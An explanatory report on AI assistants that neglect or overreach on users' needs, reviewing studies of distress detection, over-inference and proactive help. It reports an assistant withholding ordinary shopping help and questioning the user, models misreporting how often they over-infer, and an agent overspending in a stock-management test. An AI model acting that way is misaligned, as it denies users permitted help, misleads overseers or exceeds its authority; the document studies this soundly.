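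The developer would then test all four on new files, measuring how often each finds a bug when asked, how often it acts well when the prompt describes the bug, and how often it acts well on an ordinary request. Suppose the assistant initially finds 60% of the bugs and acts well on 70% of those described in the prompt. If it acts equally well on bugs it finds itself, it should act well on 42% of ordinary requests (0.6 × 0.7).

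| Training | Finds the bug | Acts well when told | Expected on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Finding bugs | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Handling bugs | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Results like these in the first two columns would show that a developer can train each property without changing the other. If the first copy started rewriting code without permission, its score for acting would fall below 70%, and training for attentiveness would have caused overreach. If both columns matched the table but the first copy still succeeded in only 45% of ordinary requests, the training would have taught it to find bugs when asked, but not to look for them or use what it found while doing something else.

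## Telling neglect from overreach and choosing when to act

Neglect and overreach each have two causes, and a fix aimed at the wrong one can make an assistant worse. For example, an assistant that finds bugs only when asked needs a different fix from one that notices them but doesn't mention them. A developer can usually narrow down the cause by reading the assistant's records, then repeating the conversation with the user's actual situation added to the prompt.

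| Cause | What the records show | With the true situation added | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need missed | No sign of it in the reply, the visible reasoning or a detector's output | The assistant acts well | Supply more context or train it to notice |
| Need seen and ignored | The reasoning or a detector identifies the need, but the reply doesn't deal with it | It still does too little | Train the reply, or make detection trigger a set response |
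| Need imagined | The assistant relies on a claim that nothing the user wrote supports | It stops | Keep guesses apart from facts and ask before relying on them |
| Need seen and too much done | The assistant describes the need correctly, then goes beyond what the user wants or has allowed | It still does too much | Narrow its permissions and train it on users who want less |

Because the added text can also act as a reminder, a developer should look for the same pattern in many conversations before retraining anything.

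### Warnings in an earlier conversation

Some products use a classifier, separate from the assistant, to detect dangerous situations. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT sometimes showed content that its safeguards should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds. That works if the classifier scored the missed cases higher than harmless ones. If it scored them the same, a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms, and the classifier would need better evidence to tell them apart.

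Often the missing evidence is in an earlier message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary but mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI now has a separate model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when there is a serious safety concern. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, the changes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

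OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still failed. The company also trained ChatGPT to use the context more carefully, so the improvement reflects both noticing and acting. Its scores for the notes are closer to a measure of noticing alone, averaging 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations.

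### Sympathy followed by the wrong answer

An assistant can show that it noticed something and still leave a dangerous need unmet. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to signs of serious mental illness. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms. In one, the user mentions losing their job and then asks a factual question that, in context, signals a risk of suicide. GPT-4o said it was sorry about the job and then answered the question.

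GPT-4o's sympathy shows that it registered the loss, but not that it recognised the danger. In another run, which followed part of a real therapy transcript, it also urged the user to consider contacting a mental health professional, then gave the information anyway. That is better evidence that the model noticed a need and ignored it. Asking the model directly whether the user might be at risk would strengthen this evidence.

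The 16 human therapists who took the test responded appropriately 93% of the time, significantly more often than any of the models. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models scored below 80%, and five commercial therapy chatbots scored about 50%. These models are old now, and the test's ten messages cover few of the ways a person might show distress.

Moore and colleagues gave the models a prompt summarising clinical guidelines, such as not enabling suicidal thoughts, and this greatly improved their replies. Because the guidelines contain no facts about the particular user, part of the original problem was probably in how the models acted, although a list of dangers may also have made them more likely to detect one.

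### Facts the assistant made up

When an assistant responds to a need the user doesn't have, it has often started from a made-up fact about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. An assistant might conclude that this person is probably single and suggest dating apps, though nothing they said shows that they are single or want to date.

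The MirageBench benchmark has 150 invented users, who each reveal three facts about themselves. Fifty of the users fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them and fifty do neither. Twelve models carried out six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the twelve, judged 143,616 claims the models made about the users. It counted claims as over-inference if they relied on a stereotype or had no basis in the three facts.

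The models over-inferred in 35% to 49% of their claims, averaging 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B the highest. On average, 31.1% of claims were fabrications and 10.5% were stereotypes. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was an over-inference.

Rates varied widely by task, from 27% for concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, to 59% for imaginative ones, such as describing the apartment. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires invention, and the judge counted inventions even when the task called for them or the guess happened to be true. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would invent something about the shop owner while fixing her code.

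Asking models how often they over-infer is a bad way to choose between them. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its own claims as over-inferences, while the judge classified 48.7% of them that way. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it (correlation −0.60), though with so few models the true correlation could be near zero. A model's own audit is more useful for ranking its claims. Given one over-inferred claim and one acceptable claim from the same model, the audits ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time.

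Guesses can do more harm when an assistant stores them. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, twelve models updated a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred attributes at a roughly steady rate, and the five that accumulated them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The pilot had only two users, and the prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes, which may explain much of the result. A developer could have the assistant store the user's words beside each inference, so a later check can delete any inference they don't support.

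### Distress recognised and two opposite mistakes

The same recognised need can lead one assistant to do too little about it and another to do too much. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three models conversations in which a user says the day felt like dying and asks for help to keep going. The user then describes being treated as past their prime at thirty. In the final message, the user asks for a luxury item, a famous partner or a thinner body, depending on the version, hoping it will win other people's respect.

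Each model answered each version 100 times. Two people coded every final reply for whether it told the user that what they wanted wouldn't resolve their distress, and whether it still helped them pursue it.

| Model | Said it wouldn't resolve the distress | Helped the user pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

The models were about equally likely to address the user's distress, so whether they addressed it can't explain why their help differed so much. GPT and Grok usually warned the user and then gave detailed advice on making the purchase anyway. Lee worries that a distressed user will take the advice and ignore the warning. Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for replies that first agree that the user has suffered an injustice and then treat this as a reason to help with the purchase.

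Claude did the reverse. When the user asked about a luxury item, it gave no shopping information and asked an average of four questions about the user's life. It did more about the distress than the user had requested and nothing about the request, so a single reply contained both overreach and neglect. A tester who gave each reply only one label would miss one of the two.

The 900 replies come from only three scripted conversations, and repeating a script mainly shows how consistent a model is, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. No users rated the replies. The coding also treats almost any help with the request as a fault, but someone could reasonably want to hear both that a handbag won't change how people treat them and which handbags are well made. The study is therefore better evidence of what the models did than of which model was right.

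As a repair, Lee proposes adding the smallest remark that offers the user another way to understand their distress, without disputing their goal. Nobody has tested whether this helps.

Overreach does more harm when the assistant can act for itself. In the STOCKTAKE stock-management test, DeepSeek's model correctly recognised a canal closure but overspent in response. A spending limit or a rule that someone must approve large orders might have helped, but clearer information about the closure wouldn't have.

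### Too quiet or too ready to speak

An assistant that stays silent too often may be bad at recognising needs, or may recognise them but require too much certainty before it speaks. A tester can begin to separate these by scoring the assistant both when there is a need and when there is none. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with transcripts of real speech from work, study and daily life. At each of 3,936 points in 100 sessions, a model had to offer help or report that nobody needed any. About 42% of the points contained a need.

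Xie and colleagues conclude that many models are good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. Averaging the two scores gives an assistant that never speaks 50%, however few needs there are. The average still hides an important difference, which signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can bring out:

sensitivity = *z*(share of needs met) − *z*(share of needless interruptions)

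Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is zero for a model that speaks equally often whether or not there is a need, and it stays the same if the model only lowers its threshold for speaking. The last column of the table shows the sensitivity calculated from the published scores with this formula.

| Model | Correct when there is a need | Correct when there is none | Average | Sensitivity |
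|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 1.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18.8% | 85.4% | 52.1% | 0.17 |

Claude Haiku met far fewer needs than GPT-5 Nano, but their sensitivity was similar. Haiku seems to have been about as good at telling when someone needed help, but with a much higher threshold for speaking. With the best threshold for its sensitivity, its average would rise to about 73%. The same adjustment would raise Flash-Lite's average by only a point or so, because it could barely tell when anyone needed help. Making Flash-Lite speak more often would mostly replace neglect with overreach.

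This calculation assumes that the evidence for a need follows a bell curve. A model that intervened got credit only if another model, GPT-5.2, judged its response correct, so the scores don't measure recognition of a need alone. Some of Haiku's failures may therefore be unsuitable offers of help. Xie and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged or discouraged intervention and reported each model's best result, so a simple instruction evidently didn't give Haiku a better balance.

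Training Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 100,000 examples produced IntentFlow and raised the model's sensitivity from 0.66 to 2.00. IntentFlow met many more needs while interrupting needlessly only slightly more often, so the training did more than make the model talkative. The same researchers made the model, the training data and the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

An assistant can also drift toward neglect or overreach during a conversation. Between the first four turns and turns 57 to 60, GPT-5 Mini became too quiet, and its score when there was a need fell from 80.3% to 51.0%. Over the same span, Gemini 3 Flash became too ready to interrupt, and its score when there was no need fell from 96.2% to 72.9%. A test that stopped after a few turns would miss both faults.

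### Detecting distress in deployed products

OpenAI and Anthropic both detect signs of distress separately from grading replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

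Such rare events are hard to detect without false alarms. In a million messages, 500 would contain these signs. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 real cases and nearly 10,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. OpenAI explains this trade-off but doesn't give its detector's error rates.

The company grades replies against written descriptions of good and bad behaviour. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations and found that it gave 52% fewer undesired replies. But across the sensitive topics they reviewed, clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so some apparent errors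 may be differences of opinion.

Later models have not improved on every measure. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August safety report, describes long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. In those about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its trials with real users and is investigating the difference.

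On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small classifier to look for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines and other human support. The banner doesn't depend on Claude's reply, so a user may see it even if Claude misses the need. Anthropic grades Claude's replies in separate tests.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. It refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics. The refusal rate matters because an assistant could do well on the dangerous messages by refusing everything that mentioned suicide.

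A written policy can change how newer Claude models reply. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai. Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 on many kinds of harmful requests, using the same weights with and without those instructions, and found that 94.67% of its replies were harmless without them and 99.53% with them. The instructions may have improved noticing as well as acting, since they can describe what to look for.

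A model that scores well on dangerous requests can still overreach in what its replies contain. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm.

Separate records of detection and response would also help after something goes wrong. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death lawsuit involving a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Such encouragement doesn't establish that the rest of a conversation was safe, as GPT-4o's reply in the study by Moore and colleagues illustrates. To find the cause of a failure, an investigator would need to know what the system detected before each reply and what it did as a result.

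### A ladder of responses

The table arranges an assistant's options for the shop owner's voucher bug from the least to the most intervention.

| Response | What the assistant does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Fixes only the crash | The evidence is weak, or she has said she doesn't want to hear about vouchers |
| Mention | Adds a line about the bug | The evidence is good and she can decide what to do |
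| Ask | Asks whether reloading should apply the voucher again | Her answer would change what it does next |
| Offer | Prepares a fix in a copy of the file | She will probably want it and can easily discard it |
| Act | Changes the live code | She has allowed it, and a mistake would cost little or be easy to undo |

The order isn't fixed. Asking the owner whether she is depressed would be more intrusive than a kind remark about her early start.

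Suppose the assistant notices a possible bug while she is asleep. If the bug is real, leaving it until morning would cost her shop $50. If it isn't, pausing all vouchers would cost $10, and she could turn them back on at once. A mistaken rewrite of the payment code could cost $200. If either action would prevent the whole loss, then under the threshold rule from decision theory, the assistant should pause the vouchers when it is more than 17% sure of the bug, but rewrite the code only when it is more than 80% sure. Pausing requires much less confidence because it is so easy to reverse.

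But even if the assistant were 99% confident, it would still need her permission to do either. She decides which actions it may take, and it chooses among them by weighing cost, confidence and reversibility. If she has allowed it only to edit a test copy, it can prepare the fix there and send her an urgent message. She could also agree in advance that it may pause vouchers whenever they seem to be losing money.

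Distress detection follows similar reasoning, except that people have seldom agreed in advance to what happens when they are flagged. Even if only 4% of flags are right, showing a helpline banner is sensible because it barely inconveniences someone who isn't in distress. Contacting somebody's family on the same evidence would usually be wrong. An intermediate option is to have a more careful model write the reply. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to do this, sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. When users or other people report a concern directly, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is before deciding what to do.

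IntentFlow can also gather more evidence before it decides whether to help. At each step it chooses between staying silent, replying quickly and searching what it has stored about the user, and it may still stay silent after a search. Xie and colleagues describe its aim as the value of the help minus the burden of intrusion, weighted by a number, λ. Choosing λ requires a judgement about what users want. A developer could let each user adjust it, as Lumière's users could with their volume control.

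### The objection from paternalism

An assistant that looks for more needs will find more reasons to interfere. Someone who asks for a handbag recommendation should get one without being questioned about their self-esteem. Adults often make choices that a caring friend would question, and an assistant knows far less about them than a friend does.

One reply is that most of the ladder leaves the decision with the user. Someone who hears GPT's warning that a bag won't win respect can still buy the bag. Withholding the information, as Claude did, is much harder to defend when the product is legal and safe. Remarks can also become patronising if an assistant repeats them after the user has rejected them, so a tester should check whether it stops.

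An assistant can also fail to respect someone by staying silent. The shop owner can't choose whether to fix a bug she doesn't know about, so telling her gives her more control over her shop. This argument is strongest for facts the user lacks and weaker for feelings and motives, which the user usually knows better than the assistant.

The hardest cases arise when a person may be in danger and asks for something that would increase it. Refusing dangerous details limits their choice but may prevent a death. That justifies refusing the details and offering support, but not treating every unhappy user as incapable of deciding what to buy. Assistants may not be able to make this distinction reliably. Common Sense Media, which assessed Claude's suitability for teenagers, found that it offered crisis resources when users signalled an emergency, but often failed to balance giving information, listening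 and referring people elsewhere for help. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

### The objection from privacy

Paternalism is mainly an objection to how an assistant acts, but privacy is also an objection to what it notices. An assistant that infers from someone's messages that they are ill has formed a sensitive belief about them, even if it never mentions the illness. If the product stores that belief, other people might see it. If the belief is wrong, the user may have no chance to correct it.

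Mentioning an inference can also be intrusive. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, counts three behaviours as over-personalisation: revealing sensitive inferences, bringing up a user's interests too often, and adding personal details to requests that don't need them. So an assistant may correctly infer a need and still do better not to reveal that it knows.

The simplest protection is to use only what the user has written in the current conversation, but an assistant that does this will miss some needs that are apparent only from earlier conversations. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries because warning signs in one conversation can change the meaning of a request in another.

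A narrower memory is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. These limits reduce the intrusion, but the notes are still records about people at a very bad moment. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct them.

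The case for keeping sensitive notes without asking is much weaker for ordinary needs. The shop owner could let the assistant remember that a colleague is working on the vouchers but have it forget that she had been up since four.
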